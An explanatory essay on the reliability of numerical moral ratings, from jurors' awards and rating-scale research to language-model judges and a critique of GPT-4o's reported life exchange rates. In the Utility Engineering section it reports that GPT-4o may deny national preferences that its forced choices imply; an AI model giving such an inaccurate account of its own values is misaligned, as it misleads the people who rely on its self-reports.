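Suppose three jurors all rate one case 3 and another case 6. To set an award, the first juror allows $10,000 per point, the second $100,000 and the third $1 million, so for the worse case they propose $60,000, $600,000 and $6 million. Their awards differ by a factor of a hundred even though their ratings are identical, because each juror converts outrage into money at a different rate. A jury's median award therefore depends on which rates its members use. On a scale from 0 to 6, the labeled ends largely serve as a modulus, a shared reference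 point for assigning numbers, because everyone knows that 6 is as bad as the scale allows.

Asking how wrong something is from 0 to 10 resembles the outrage question. Asking for a moral exchange rate, meaning how many of one kind of life or good equal one of another, is more like the dollar question. If someone asks how many chickens' lives are worth one human life, the scale has no upper limit and there is no agreed reference case. Two people could feel much the same about chickens, yet one could answer a thousand and the other a million.

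The agreement on outrage is easy to overrate, however, because a scale with a maximum limits how far apart two answers can be, and a median of twelve people hides disagreement among them. The cases also involved companies that injured their customers, a subject on which people broadly share norms. Sunstein makes clear that agreement depends on such shared norms, so there is much less reason to expect it on a contested moral question such as eating meat.

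Discussion can make a group's judgment more extreme than the average of its members' views. In a later experiment that Sunstein describes, about 3,000 people first gave private ratings of deserved punishment from 0 to 8 and then deliberated in juries of six. Deliberation made juries more lenient when their members had favored mild punishment and more severe when they had favored severe punishment. It also raised dollar awards. For a man who nearly drowned on a defective yacht, the median individual award was $450,000 and the median jury award was $1 million. In 27% of cases, the jury awarded at least as much as its harshest member had wanted beforehand. One jury whose members had proposed between $200,000 and $10 million settled on $50 million.

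### How many points people can use

A score from 0 to 10 with one decimal place has 101 possible values. Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, tested whether people can make use of that many. They asked 149 people, mostly students, to rate the service in a shop or restaurant they had visited. Each person answered the same five questions on eleven different scales, which had from 2 to 11 points or 101, and 129 of them repeated the exercise one to three weeks later. They also rated the scales themselves from 0 to 100. Some of the results were:

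| Points on the scale | Test-retest reliability | Ease of use | Lets me express my feelings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 79 | 18 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 82 | 52 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 82 | 69 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 81 | 73 |
| 11 | 0.92 | 77 | 73 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 74 | 79 |

Reliability rose until the scales had seven to ten points and then fell. The drop between scales with 8 or 9 points and the 101-point scale was small but statistically significant. Yet people thought the 101-point scale let them express their feelings best, although they also found it the hardest to use. People can evidently feel that they have expressed themselves more exactly without being more likely to give the same rating again.

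Other research also finds little benefit beyond about seven points. Lozano, García-Cueto and Muñiz (2008), in *Effect of the Number of Response Categories*, simulated answers to 30 questions, varying the number of options, the sample size and how closely the questions were related. They concluded that four to seven options are best, with "scarce" gains from seven upward. An earlier simulation that Preston and Colman cite found that seven categories worked about as well as a hundred.

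A fine scale does little harm by itself, and a 101-point scale was still more reliable than a two-point one, but readers may take the last digit too seriously. If ratings on a 101-point scale have a standard deviation of 20, the standard error is about 6 points at a reliability of 0.90. At the 0.66 that researchers found for moral dilemmas, it would be about 12 points, or 1.2 on a scale from 0 to 10. Nobody has shown that the best number of points for rating restaurants is also the best for rating wrongs, but moral ratings are so much less stable that they seem unlikely to support a finer scale.

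### Averages that come out in the wrong order

Psychologists routinely average ratings, even though the ratings may show only an order and the numbers attached to the options could have been different. Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, looked at articles that mentioned Likert scales (such as "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree") in three leading psychology journals. Every article that analyzed such ordinal data treated the steps between options as equal. According to the tutorial *Ordinal Models*, there were 68 such articles.

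Liddell and Kruschke showed that researchers can, as a result, find a difference between two groups where none exists (a false alarm), overlook a real difference (a miss), or get the difference backwards (an inversion).

All three can occur because a rating scale squeezes a wide range of feelings into a few boxes. As a graph in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* shows, the average rating then depends on how spread out the feelings are as well as on how strong they are on average. Suppose that people's condemnation of an act has a strength that can exceed 7, but the form stops at 7, "extremely wrong". Anyone who feels more strongly than that still has to answer 7. Compare four acts:

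| Act | Strength of feeling | Average feeling | Average rating | Compared with act A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | everyone at 7 | 7 | 7 | |
| B | half at 5, half at 9 | 7 | 6 | false alarm |
| C | half at 7, half at 9 | 8 | 7 | miss |
| D | half at 6, half at 10 | 8 | 6.5 | inversion |

People condemn D more strongly than A on average, but D's average rating is lower. Asking a million people would not fix this, because everyone whose condemnation is at 10 would still answer 7. Averaging several questions with the same fault doesn't fix it either, as Liddell and Kruschke also showed.

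Some researchers recommend ordered-probit models, which assume that feelings follow a bell curve and estimate its center, its width and the cut-off points between answers. If that assumption is roughly right, the models correct for unequal steps between answers and for answers crowded at the ends of the scale. They also assume that feelings lie on an interval scale, which is one of the things critics of moral measurement dispute.

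Other statisticians are less concerned about using ordinary averages. In simulations, *The reliability of parametric methods in the case of rating scales* (2023) found that standard tests worked well on rating scales and needed samples only about 25% larger than they would for continuous measurements. Those simulations mainly addressed whether the tests work on data that don't follow a bell curve. They are less reassuring when answers cluster at one end of the scale and the groups differ in spread, which is likely with moral ratings of serious wrongs because many people will choose the maximum.

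### Averaging over many people

Averaging many people's ratings reduces random error, as averaging a model's repeated answers does, because ratings that are too high by chance tend to cancel out ratings that are too low. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, the average across 10,000 people has a standard error of only 0.015. A large survey can therefore justify reporting its average with decimals, even though no respondent could justify that precision in their own rating.

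But random error is only part of why ratings differ. The retest correlation of 0.66 for dilemmas implies that about two thirds of the variance in ratings of a dilemma comes from lasting differences between people, and only one third from inconsistency in each person's own ratings. We would expect lasting differences if people hold different principles. Averaging gives a precise estimate of the middle of that disagreement but doesn't show who is right.

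Suppose half of a population thinks only human interests count and rates the wrongness of eating meat at 2, while the other half thinks animal pain counts fully and rates it at 8. A survey of 10,000 people would put the average at 5, give or take 0.06, though nobody believes 5 is the right score. If the second group grew to 60% because its members had more children, the average would rise to 5.6, even though nobody had learned anything about animals or ethics. Reporting each group's rating and size would be more informative than reporting the average.

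Even when nearly everyone agrees on a moral judgment, whether it is right may remain an open question. In another experiment Sunstein recounts, researchers told people how likely it had been that a defendant's wrongdoing would be detected. According to the economic theory of deterrence, penalties should be higher when wrongdoers usually escape, because the threat is otherwise too weak. The respondents' awards did not change with the odds of detection, and in a companion experiment a strong majority rejected judges' decisions to reduce penalties on the grounds that detection was likely. An economist could conclude that nearly everyone makes the same mistake, but a retributivist, who thinks punishment should match the wrong, could reply that nearly everyone is right, and more ratings would not settle their disagreement.

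## How model ratings change with repetition, wording and scale

Researchers can test a language model's consistency far more thoroughly than a person's. People remember their answers, so psychologists wait about a week before asking again. A model has no record of its earlier answers in a fresh conversation, so researchers can ask it the same question thousands of times. They can repeat the question word for word, reword it while keeping the moral facts the same, or change the numbers on the scale. Most rewording experiments use moral questions but collect verdicts instead of scores, while most scale experiments collect scores for summaries, chatbot replies and computer code instead of moral acts.

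### Asking the same question again

Some of the variation between repeats is intentional. The software that draws each token has a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, it draws according to the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures shift the odds further toward the more likely tokens, and at 0 the software always picks the most likely one.

Models often give different answers to the same prompt even at a temperature of 0, which should make the answers identical. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) names two sources of variation besides temperature, which are tiny rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic and unannounced updates to the model by its provider. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had seven models grade the same texts twice at temperature 0, with identical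 instructions. Gemma-4-31B gave the same score both times to 98% of a set of summaries. Qwen3.5-27B did so for only 64% of a set of chatbot replies, which it graded from 1 to 10.

Moral ratings also vary when a question is repeated. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, asked ten recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, run at a temperature of 1, to rate actions in moral dilemmas. For 40% of the repeated questions, the model gave the same number every time. That share ranged from about 10% to 79%, depending on the model and its settings.

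Repeats on a single day can also miss slower changes. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) asked GPT-4o 1,000 times whether to pull the lever in the trolley problem, and it answered yes 30% of the time. Nine days later, the same version of the model answered yes to the same prompt 14 out of 100 times. The rate was stable within each day, but the precise figure from the first 1,000 answers was out of date nine days later. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI changed something around the model, such as its safety filters.

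### Rewording the question

The largest test of rewording is *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026). It used 2,939 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask who was at fault. One model rewrote each post in eleven ways. Four other models then blamed the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one, or asked for more information. The study compared 129,156 of these judgments with each model's most common verdict in three runs on the original post. Because the models gave verdicts rather than scores, a "flip" is a change from one category to another.

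Rewrites that made only surface changes, such as removing one sentence or changing the weather in the story, flipped 7.5% of verdicts. Rewrites that changed the point of view, retelling the story in the third person or in the first person without the forum's jargon, flipped 24.3%. The researchers also left some posts unchanged and moved their own instructions from the user's message to the system message, the text a developer uses to set up a model before the user writes anything.

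| Model | Three identical runs disagree | Surface changes flip the verdict | Point of view flips the verdict | Moving the instructions flips the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 39% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 19% |

van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the surface changes did little more than ordinary repetition, because the models disagreed with themselves on 4 to 13% of posts anyway. That comparison is a bit too generous to the models. Three runs have more chances to disagree with one another than one new run has to depart from the usual verdict. If a model strays from its usual verdict 1% of the time, its three runs will disagree on about 3% of posts. Averaged over the four models, the runs disagreed on 8.3% of posts, so repetition alone would probably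 have flipped only 3 to 6% of verdicts. Surface changes seem to have a small effect of their own.

Point of view has a much larger effect, but that isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone who describes their own quarrel has an interest in looking good, so a sensible reader may discount their story. The same story in the third person seems to come from a bystander, so a model could reasonably judge it differently even though the facts are the same.

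Verdicts changed most often in close cases. Those that blamed everyone or no one changed 2.7 times as often as those that blamed one party. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea, because caffeine tends to make her anxious. Three of the four models said no one was at fault. After a rewrite replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him.

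A model can give consistent verdicts when a prompt is repeated and still change many of them when the prompt is rearranged. GPT-4.1 was the steadiest of the four models, with identical verdicts in all three runs on 96% of posts, yet it changed 39% of its verdicts when the same instructions appeared in a different place. This part of the study used 100 posts chosen to include equal numbers of four verdicts, which gave it more than the usual share of close cases, so the 39% is not directly comparable with the 7.3% or the 17.2%. Across the four models, 23% of verdicts changed when the prompt asked for an explanation first. When the models received the post with no instructions, they mostly gave sympathetic advice, and the share of answers blaming the narrator fell from 38% to 9%.

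Himmelreich found even larger swings on the trolley problem. The original prompt, used in an earlier study, was "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" with an instruction to answer yes or no. GPT-4o answered yes in 14% of cases and mostly refused or gave no clear answer. It answered yes every time when the prompt described the situation instead of naming it, and in 99% of cases when the question was whether pulling the lever was morally permissible. The earlier study had suggested that OpenAI's reasoning models were more utilitarian than GPT-4o, but on this case the difference seems to have come largely from GPT-4o's refusals.

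Some of these prompts differ in meaning, however. When Himmelreich asked GPT-4o-mini about pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, it answered yes 7% of the time to "should I" and 92% of the time to "is it morally permissible". Someone could consistently hold both views, because an act can be permissible without being what you should do. But the model also answered yes to the trolley question when the prompt swapped the meanings of yes and no, which no moral view explains.

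Longer answers don't necessarily avoid the problem. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, asked three small open models three related questions about each scenario. AI agents and human annotators turned the free-text answers into logical statements about what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden, and the researchers then checked pairs of answers for contradictions. The share of contradictory pairs ranged from almost none to 78%. The questions differed slightly in moral content, so this result is weaker evidence about the effect of rewording alone than the Reddit study is.

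### Ratings and yes-no answers

A small change in a model's rating of an act can flip its verdict. Suppose a model approves of any act that it would rate above 5 for acceptability. If a new wording lowers its rating of one act from 5.2 to 4.7, its verdict flips. The same half-point drop would not change its verdict on an act rated 9. Flip rates are therefore a poor measure of how much a model's scores would move.

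Huang measured both kinds of answer on the same dilemmas. In each one, a person can harm someone or break a moral rule for the greater good, or can take an alternative course that keeps to the rule. To get ratings, Huang asked how acceptable each of the two courses was. The question came in three wordings (whether the course was "acceptable", whether it was "right" and whether one "should" take it), on two scales (0 to 10 and 0 to 100), and with either the high or the low end meaning approval. Huang converted every rating to a number between 0 and 1 and subtracted:

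stance = acceptability of breaking the rule − acceptability of keeping it

The stance runs from −1 to 1. Its standard deviation across equivalent versions of the question ranged from 0.10 to 0.21, depending on the model and its settings, with a median of 0.14.

For the yes-no version, Huang asked "Do you approve?" and, separately, "Do you oppose?". A consistent model answers yes to one and no to the other. A model that always says no to both, seeming to reject the act in one answer and accept it in the other, gets a bias score of −1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its reasoning switched off scored −0.91, though fewer than half of its sets of answers were complete enough to use. Most of this bias came from a tendency to choose the word "no", and the rest from a tendency to choose whichever option came last.

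These results favor asking a model for ratings over asking it for yes-no answers. The two figures are not quite comparable, since 0.14 is a typical spread over many versions and 0.91 is the largest average gap between two versions. Several models also had yes-no biases close to zero, but only ratings were reasonably steady for every model in the study.

Reasonably steady is still too rough for decimals. If the two ratings behind a stance err independently, a spread of 0.14 in their difference implies about 0.1 in each of them, which is a whole point on a scale from 0 to 10. Repetition caused little of this. For the median model, only about 10% of the variation in stance came from repeating the same question, and 90% came from changing its form. The choice between "acceptable", "right" and "should" accounted for nearly half of the effect of form, and the switch from 0–10 to 0–100 for only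 2 to 3%. (Some of the effect of wording may be legitimate, because the three words don't mean exactly the same thing.)

A researcher who needs a decision can also let the model state it in its own words and have another model classify the answer. When Huang tried this, 97.5% of answers chose one course of action, and classifiers from two companies agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both had classified. The decisions correlated strongly with the ratings (median 0.87).

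Balancing the yes-no questions is a less certain remedy, because the bias Huang measured in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna depended on the wording, much as the answers themselves do. The model had almost no bias when Huang swapped "approve" and "oppose". But when the letters A and B stood for yes and no, it favored yes by 0.42, whichever letter meant yes. When Huang repeated the test with fully rewritten questions instead of changing one verb, the bias shrank to between 0.07 and 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero.

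### Changing the numbers on the scale

A change of scale should be the most harmless of the three manipulations, because it leaves the question alone and changes only the labels for the answers. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, tested this with thirteen ranges. GPT-5-mini graded the same answers to problems in mathematics, science, coding and conversation on every range, with the same criteria each time. The researchers then converted each score to a scale from 0 to 100:

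converted score = 100 × (score − lowest possible) ÷ (highest possible − lowest possible)

On a scale converted to run from 0 to 100, a score of 1.11 on a range from 0.74 to 1.48 becomes 50. A judge that follows the scale should give the same item about the same converted score on every range. But when GPT-5-mini used the range from 0.74 to 1.48, 24.0% of its converted scores differed by more than 10 points from those it gave on a scale from 0 to 5.

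Odd ranges, such as 0.74 to 1.48, help explain what goes wrong, even though they are unlikely to be used for moral scores. On a range from 6.2 to 7.2, GPT-5-mini gave 7.0 in 58.5% of cases. It seems to have treated the round number as the top mark, although 7.0 converts to only 80 out of 100. On the scale from 0 to 5, where the top mark is itself a round number, it gave a 5 in 78.9% of cases. The model apparently tends to give certain numbers and doesn't fully adjust for the range. Telling it to give excellent answers the maximum helped much more in mathematics than in open-ended conversation. With the range from 6.2 to 7.2, the share of scores that were off by more than 10 points fell from 65% to 3% in mathematics and from 97% to 72% in conversation.

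Ordinary scales did better than unusual ones. The published counts imply that about 10% of scores moved by more than 10 points between the 0–5 and 0–10 scales, and about 11% between 0–5 and 0–100. Much of that movement could be noise between repeated runs, so the evidence against ordinary scales is fairly weak compared with the strong evidence against unusual ones. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, the same model, GPT-5-mini, changed its score on about a fifth of the summaries it graded twice on an unchanged scale.

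*Same Judgment, Different Scores* also found that, on average over the twelve alternative ranges, 19.9% of scores moved by more than 10 points on tasks that call for judgment, such as grading writing, compared with 11.8% on tasks with a checkable answer. Moral questions have no answer key, so they presumably belong with the judgment tasks. The effect also varied widely by model. Between the 0–5 scale and the range from 0.74 to 1.48, 5.3% of Qwen3.7-Plus's scores moved by more than 10 points, compared with 12.7% for GPT-5.4 and 99.1% for the small, older Llama-3.1-8B.

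Toxicity (how abusive or offensive a text is) is closer to a moral quality than correct mathematics is. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) varied only the scale used to rate several qualities of text, and found that toxicity ratings were the most sensitive to the scale, especially to whether it included negative numbers. Written scoring criteria did not reduce the effect. The paper points out that toxicity runs from none to a lot, so a negative score has no clear meaning. Wrongness has the same problem if 0 means a blameless act, because a score of −3 could mean anything from "slightly good" to "not very wrong".

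Huang found a much smaller effect in moral dilemmas. Scales with negative numbers, such as −10 to +10, changed the models' stances by no more than 0.06 on average. But a stance is the difference between two ratings, so a scale that raised both ratings equally would change the single scores that a user sees without changing the stance.

### Reversed scales, reordered criteria and avoided extremes

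*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* reversed a scale on which 5 meant excellent and 1 meant poor, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor. The researchers then subtracted each reversed score from 6 to convert it back. If a judge follows the labels, a text it rates 4 on the normal scale should get 2 on the reversed one, which converts back to 4.

They also repeated the normal scale to measure how often scores changed without the reversal. Accounting for this baseline changed the ranking of the judges considerably. After the reversal, Gemma-4-31B matched its original scores on 80.8% of summaries and GPT-5.4 on 81.9%. When nothing changed, Gemma matched its scores on 97.7% and GPT-5.4 on only 86.2%. Reversing the scale therefore lowered agreement by 17 percentage points for Gemma and only 4 for GPT-5.4. Across all judges and sets of texts, reversal increased disagreement in 34 of 35 comparisons.

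Averaging scores from the two scale directions brought them closer to human ratings in 13 of 14 comparisons, though usually by a small amount. Someone who wants a moral score could do the same by asking for one rating from 0 to 10 with 10 as the worst and another with 0 as the worst.

The order of the score descriptions matters too. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave models a written description of each score from 1 to 5. When they listed the descriptions from 5 down to 1, 20 to 24% of GPT-4o's scores changed at temperature 0, mostly by one point. When they replaced the numbers with letter grades, 18 to 20% changed. Some of those scores would presumably have changed if the same prompt had been run again.

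The models in a medical study avoided the ends of the scale. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had models score 597 clock drawings, which are commonly used to test for dementia, from 0 (not recognizable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). The models tended to give a 1 to drawings that deserved a 0, and a 4 to drawings that deserved a 5. GPT-5 still did this after seeing thirty scored examples that covered the whole range.

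Some avoidance of extreme scores is inevitable, since a rater who makes any mistake on a perfect drawing can only score it too low. That can't be the full explanation, because the best image models trained specifically on such drawings also made mistakes, but used the extreme scores about as often as they should. A model that avoided the extremes when scoring moral wrongs would make atrocities and trifles look closer together than it otherwise rates them. Some models clearly don't do this, at least for the plainest wrongs, since they give killing near-maximum scores. GPT-5-mini also gave the top mark to most of the answers it graded, so models don't avoid extremes in every task.

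### The smallest difference to trust

Suppose a model rates the wrongness of eating meat at 6.8 and of wearing leather at 5.5. Whether the gap means anything depends on how much each score would move for irrelevant reasons. An invented example shows how to work this out. Say that repeating a question gives scores with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and that equivalent wordings add a standard deviation of 0.6. If the two sources are independent, we add their variances, which are the squares of the standard deviations:

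SD of one score = √(0.3² + 0.6²) = √0.45 ≈ 0.67

As with people's ratings, the error in a difference is √2 times the error in one score. To allow for 95% of chance differences, we multiply by 1.96:

smallest trustworthy difference = 1.96 × √2 × 0.67 ≈ 1.9

The gap between meat and leather is 1.3 points, which could easily come from the phrasing of the two questions. The gap would have to be about 1.9 points before we could be fairly confident that this model rates meat as worse. People may notice a gap of 0.1 because the ratings include a decimal, but it is only about a nineteenth of that size. By the same method, a single answer of 6.8 is compatible with an average rating from about 5.5 to 8.1.

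Varying the wording of a question lowers the smallest trustworthy difference much more than repeating the same wording does. A hundred repeats of one wording nearly eliminate the 0.3 error from repetition but leave the 0.6 error from wording unchanged, so the threshold falls only from 1.9 to 1.7. Asking nine different wordings once each divides both errors by three and lowers the threshold to about 0.6.

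The calculation assumes that wording affects the two acts independently. If a wording raises the scores for meat and leather by the same amount, that error cancels out when we subtract, and the threshold for acts rated with the same wording drops to 1.96 × √2 × 0.3, or about 0.8. The error is probably only partly shared. Huang found that models kept roughly the same ranking of dilemmas across versions of the question, which suggests some sharing. But Huang's figures also imply a wording error of about 1 point in a single rating, instead of the invented 0.6. At that level, two independently worded scores would have to differ by about 2.8 points, even without any repeat noise.

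The threshold also covers only measured variation. It leaves out the effects of changing the scale or updating the model, and any bias that all the wordings share.

### Why a steady score can still be wrong

Setting the temperature to 0 makes a score look more certain without making it better. If a model puts 34% of its probability on 6, 33% on 7 and 33% on 8, ten repeats at a temperature of 1 would show that it has no clear preference, but at a temperature of 0 it would normally print 6 every time. In the invented example, a temperature of 0 might remove the repeat error of 0.3, but the smallest trustworthy difference would still be 1.7 because the wording error would remain.

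A score can stay steady across different questions because it measures little. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave six classic dilemmas to 13 models and had LLM judges grade the models' explanations using psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development. The stages run from fear of punishment at stage 1 to universal ethical principles at stage 6. The grades describe the kind of argument a model gives, not how wrong an act is. Average grades for the dilemmas ranged from 5.28 for a case about stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem. Three different judges also gave similar grades, with averages from 5.35 to 5.47.

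Kasat and colleagues suspect that training has taught models to sound morally mature whatever the problem, which they call "moral ventriloquism". More charitably, the models may really reason from principles, in which case a high stage in every dilemma wouldn't be a mistake. The judges may also give high grades to talk of rights and dignity because their own training favored it, as Kasat and colleagues acknowledge. Repeating the test with the same models and judges would produce the same high grades under all three explanations, so it couldn't show which is right.

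A model's ratings can also be too stable. "He left the dog in the car with the windows open" and "He left the dog in the car with the windows closed" differ by one word, but on a hot day they should get very different ratings. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) tested models on moral scenarios with small wording changes that alter the meaning, predicting that people's ratings would change more than the models' would. If models are judged only by how little their ratings change, a model that rates both dog sentences the same will wrongly score well.

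The clearest case comes from a dilemma set in Rwanda in Huang's moral ratings. Gemini 3 Flash had a stance of +0.99, close to the strongest possible support for sacrificing someone for the greater good, while the other models averaged −0.67. Huang read the raw answers and confirmed that Gemini's score didn't come from misreading the scale. Its explanations supported the sacrifice, it also chose the sacrifice in free text, and its unusual ratings held up across different versions of the questions. The other models' opposing ratings were also fairly steady. If there is a right answer about how acceptable the sacrifice is, at least one set of ratings must be badly wrong, and their consistency doesn't help to show which.

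Consistent scores are more informative when researchers can compare them with something outside the model. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated how desirable 100 personality traits are in an adult, from 1 to 9, ten times each. Their ratings were highly consistent and also close to published ratings by people. That agreement with people, unlike the consistency alone, is a reason to use the scores as estimates of what people find desirable.

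## What model scores measure

Researchers can check what a score measures by comparing it with people's ratings, measuring the same thing in a different way, or testing whether the score predicts what the model does elsewhere. The most widely quoted moral numbers from a language model do badly on some of these checks. They come from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which estimated moral exchange rates from GPT-4o's choices and reported that the model would trade roughly 10 American lives for 1 Japanese life.

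Mazeika and colleagues calculated that rate in four steps, each of which adds an assumption. GPT-4o never stated the number, and according to them it may even deny preferring one country's people to another's when asked outright.

### From forced choices to a ratio

The researchers first gave the model forced choices, which are questions that allow no neutral answer. Each question described two possible observations about the world, such as some number of Americans or some number of Japanese people being saved from terminal illness. The model had to say which it would prefer by answering only "A" or "B". The researchers typically asked each question ten times with the options in each order and counted how often the model chose each option.

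They then fitted a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It assumes that the value, or utility, of an outcome varies from one answer to the next along a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The chance of choosing outcome x over outcome y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) ÷ √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ converts a distance along the standard bell curve into a probability. If the means are 1.0 and 0.5 and both variances are 0.125, the result is Φ(0.5 ÷ 0.5) = Φ(1), or 84%. A computer searches for the means and variances that best reproduce the model's choices. It doesn't need every comparison. The main experiment used 500 outcomes, which form 124,750 pairs, but the researchers' default rule calls for only about 9,000 of them.

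The third step was a curve for quantity. For each kind of life, the researchers fitted

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

where N is the number of lives. On this curve, going from 1 life to 10 adds as much utility as going from 10 to 100. That need not mean that the model cares less about each additional life. The utilities come from how consistently it picks one option over another, so the curve may only show that its choices are as consistent between 10 and 20 lives as between 100 and 200. The researchers dropped any kind of life or person whose utilities fitted the curve poorly.

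The last step was to find the numbers at which two curves give the same utility, which is where the model should be indifferent. If both curves have the same slope *a*, the rate is

American lives per Japanese life = e^((b for Japan − b for the US) ÷ a)

The exponential makes the rate very sensitive to small errors. Suppose the slope is 0.5 and the gap between the two values of *b* is 1.15. The rate is then e^2.3, or about 10. An error of a quarter of a point in utility would change the rate to about 6 if the gap were 0.9, or about 16 if it were 1.4.

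If the slopes differ, the exchange rate changes with the number of lives. With slopes of 0.5 for Japanese lives and 0.4 for American lives, and a gap of 0.92, one Japanese life scores the same as 10 American lives, but a hundred Japanese lives score the same as about 3,150, or 32 each.

An exchange rate needs only a ranking and a point of indifference, so it can be meaningful even on an ordinal scale, unlike an average of scores from 0 to 10. But the curve-fitting used to find that point relies on the spacing of the utilities, and it can produce large errors.

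### The rates in the paper and the rates in circulation

The chart of national rates in Mazeika and colleagues covers eleven countries, with Japan set at 1. From most to least valued, they are Nigeria, Pakistan, India, Brazil, China, Japan, Italy, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. The caption gives a rate of roughly 10 American lives for 1 Japanese life, and the caption of a similar chart for religions gives roughly 10 Christian lives for 1 atheist life.

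The first version of the paper also has an overview diagram showing a trade of 2 Norwegian lives for 1 Tanzanian life, though neither country is in the chart. Another diagram, about correcting such values, equates 1 American life with 5 Norwegian lives. Together, these ratios would make one American life worth two and a half Tanzanian lives, which fits poorly with a chart that puts the United States last and the only African country first. The second diagram is labeled as an example and its ratio may be invented, or the two ratios may come from different models. Either way, readers can't treat all the ratios in the paper as measurements of GPT-4o.

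The claim that GPT-4o values a Nigerian life about 20 times as much as an American life comes from the pseudonymous blogger Arctotherium, who later estimated the ratio from the chart. Pirate Wires, an online publication, republished the analysis. Any such reading is rough because the chart's axis is logarithmic, so a small misreading of either bar changes the ratio a lot.

Another chart compares the well-being of GPT-4o itself, several famous people and a middle-class American in quality-adjusted life years. One label gives an exchange rate of 6.4 × 10²¹. About a hundred billion people have ever lived, so even if each had enjoyed a hundred years of perfect health, the total would be only 10¹³ years. The label therefore implies a trade of hundreds of millions of times all the healthy life in human history.

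No such preference appears in the model's choices. The choices behind this chart involved between about a tenth of a year and ten years of healthy life, and the formula extended the curves far beyond that range. A nearly flat curve can produce a number this large, since a utility gap of 2.5 divided by a slope of 0.05 is 50, and e^50 is about 5 × 10²¹. The choices may well show that GPT-4o strongly disfavors somebody on the list, but the size of the number comes from extrapolation.

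### A point of indifference or a wide zone

Giving an exchange rate also assumes that the model switches from one option to the other at a single point. Some evidence in Mazeika and colleagues suggests that the switch happens over a range of amounts instead. When they offered GPT-4o a choice between money and a car, it chose the car at $1,000 and the money at $10,000, regardless of which was listed first. At $3,000, it answered "A" in both orders, picking whichever option was listed first.

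The researchers interpret "always pick A" as the model expressing indifference when it has no neutral option. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick "B" in such cases.) They therefore average the results from the two orders, which turns these answers into a 50–50 split. They support this by showing that averaging makes the fitted utilities much better at predicting choices not used in the fitting. This is decent evidence that order effects tend to occur in close calls, but weaker evidence that the model uses the letter to signal indifference, since averaging would also help if the model picked "A" just out of habit when nothing else decided the answer.

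If the indifference is real, it may well cover a range of prices. Suppose GPT-4o also answered "A" in both orders at $2,000 and at $6,000. It would then be indifferent between the car and either sum, although it surely prefers $6,000 to $2,000. The same happens in the choice between a legal and a musical career, where a small raise doesn't decide the choice. A Thurstonian model would still report a single price for the car. The exchange rate for lives could also cover a range, and "10 to 1" would then be one number from a range that the calculation doesn't show.

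The fitted utilities are also noisy. A critic who re-ran the experiments with the published code found that the fit sometimes ranked $600,000 above $800,000. An author of the paper replied that the amounts usually come out in the right order when the researchers ask about every pair, and that their smaller selection of pairs gives utilities that correlate with those from the full set at 0.90 to 0.97. That is good enough for a broad ranking of outcomes, but less reassuring for an exchange rate, because an error in utility multiplies the rate.

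### Spelling out who dies

The same critic suspected that the models were answering a different question from the one the researchers intended. The prompt asked about "observations", so a model could take it as asking which piece of news it would rather hear. Most people would not let a stranger die for $30, but they would be more pleased to hear that they were getting $30 than that a stranger somewhere had recovered from an illness, because strangers recover every day.

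News can also carry bad implications. Hearing that doctors saved an American from malaria also tells someone that an American had malaria, which is surprising and might mean an outbreak. The same news about a Nigerian has no such implication, so a model that preferred it could still value both lives equally.

To remove the ambiguity, the critic added to each option what would happen to the people in the other one. Instead of "600 people are saved" against "500 people are saved", the choice became one in which 600 live and 500 die against one in which 500 live and 600 die. The results for GPT-4o were:

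| Exchange rate | Mazeika and colleagues | Re-run, same wording | Re-run, deaths spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life | roughly 10 | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | roughly 10 | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| American lives per Nigerian life | about 20, as Arctotherium read the chart | about 12 | about 2 |

On the method's logarithmic scale, the new wording removed about 70% of the gap between American and Japanese lives. Given the noise, the critic was not sure that a rate of 1.4 differed from 1. But the three countries stayed in the same order, with Nigeria first and the United States last.

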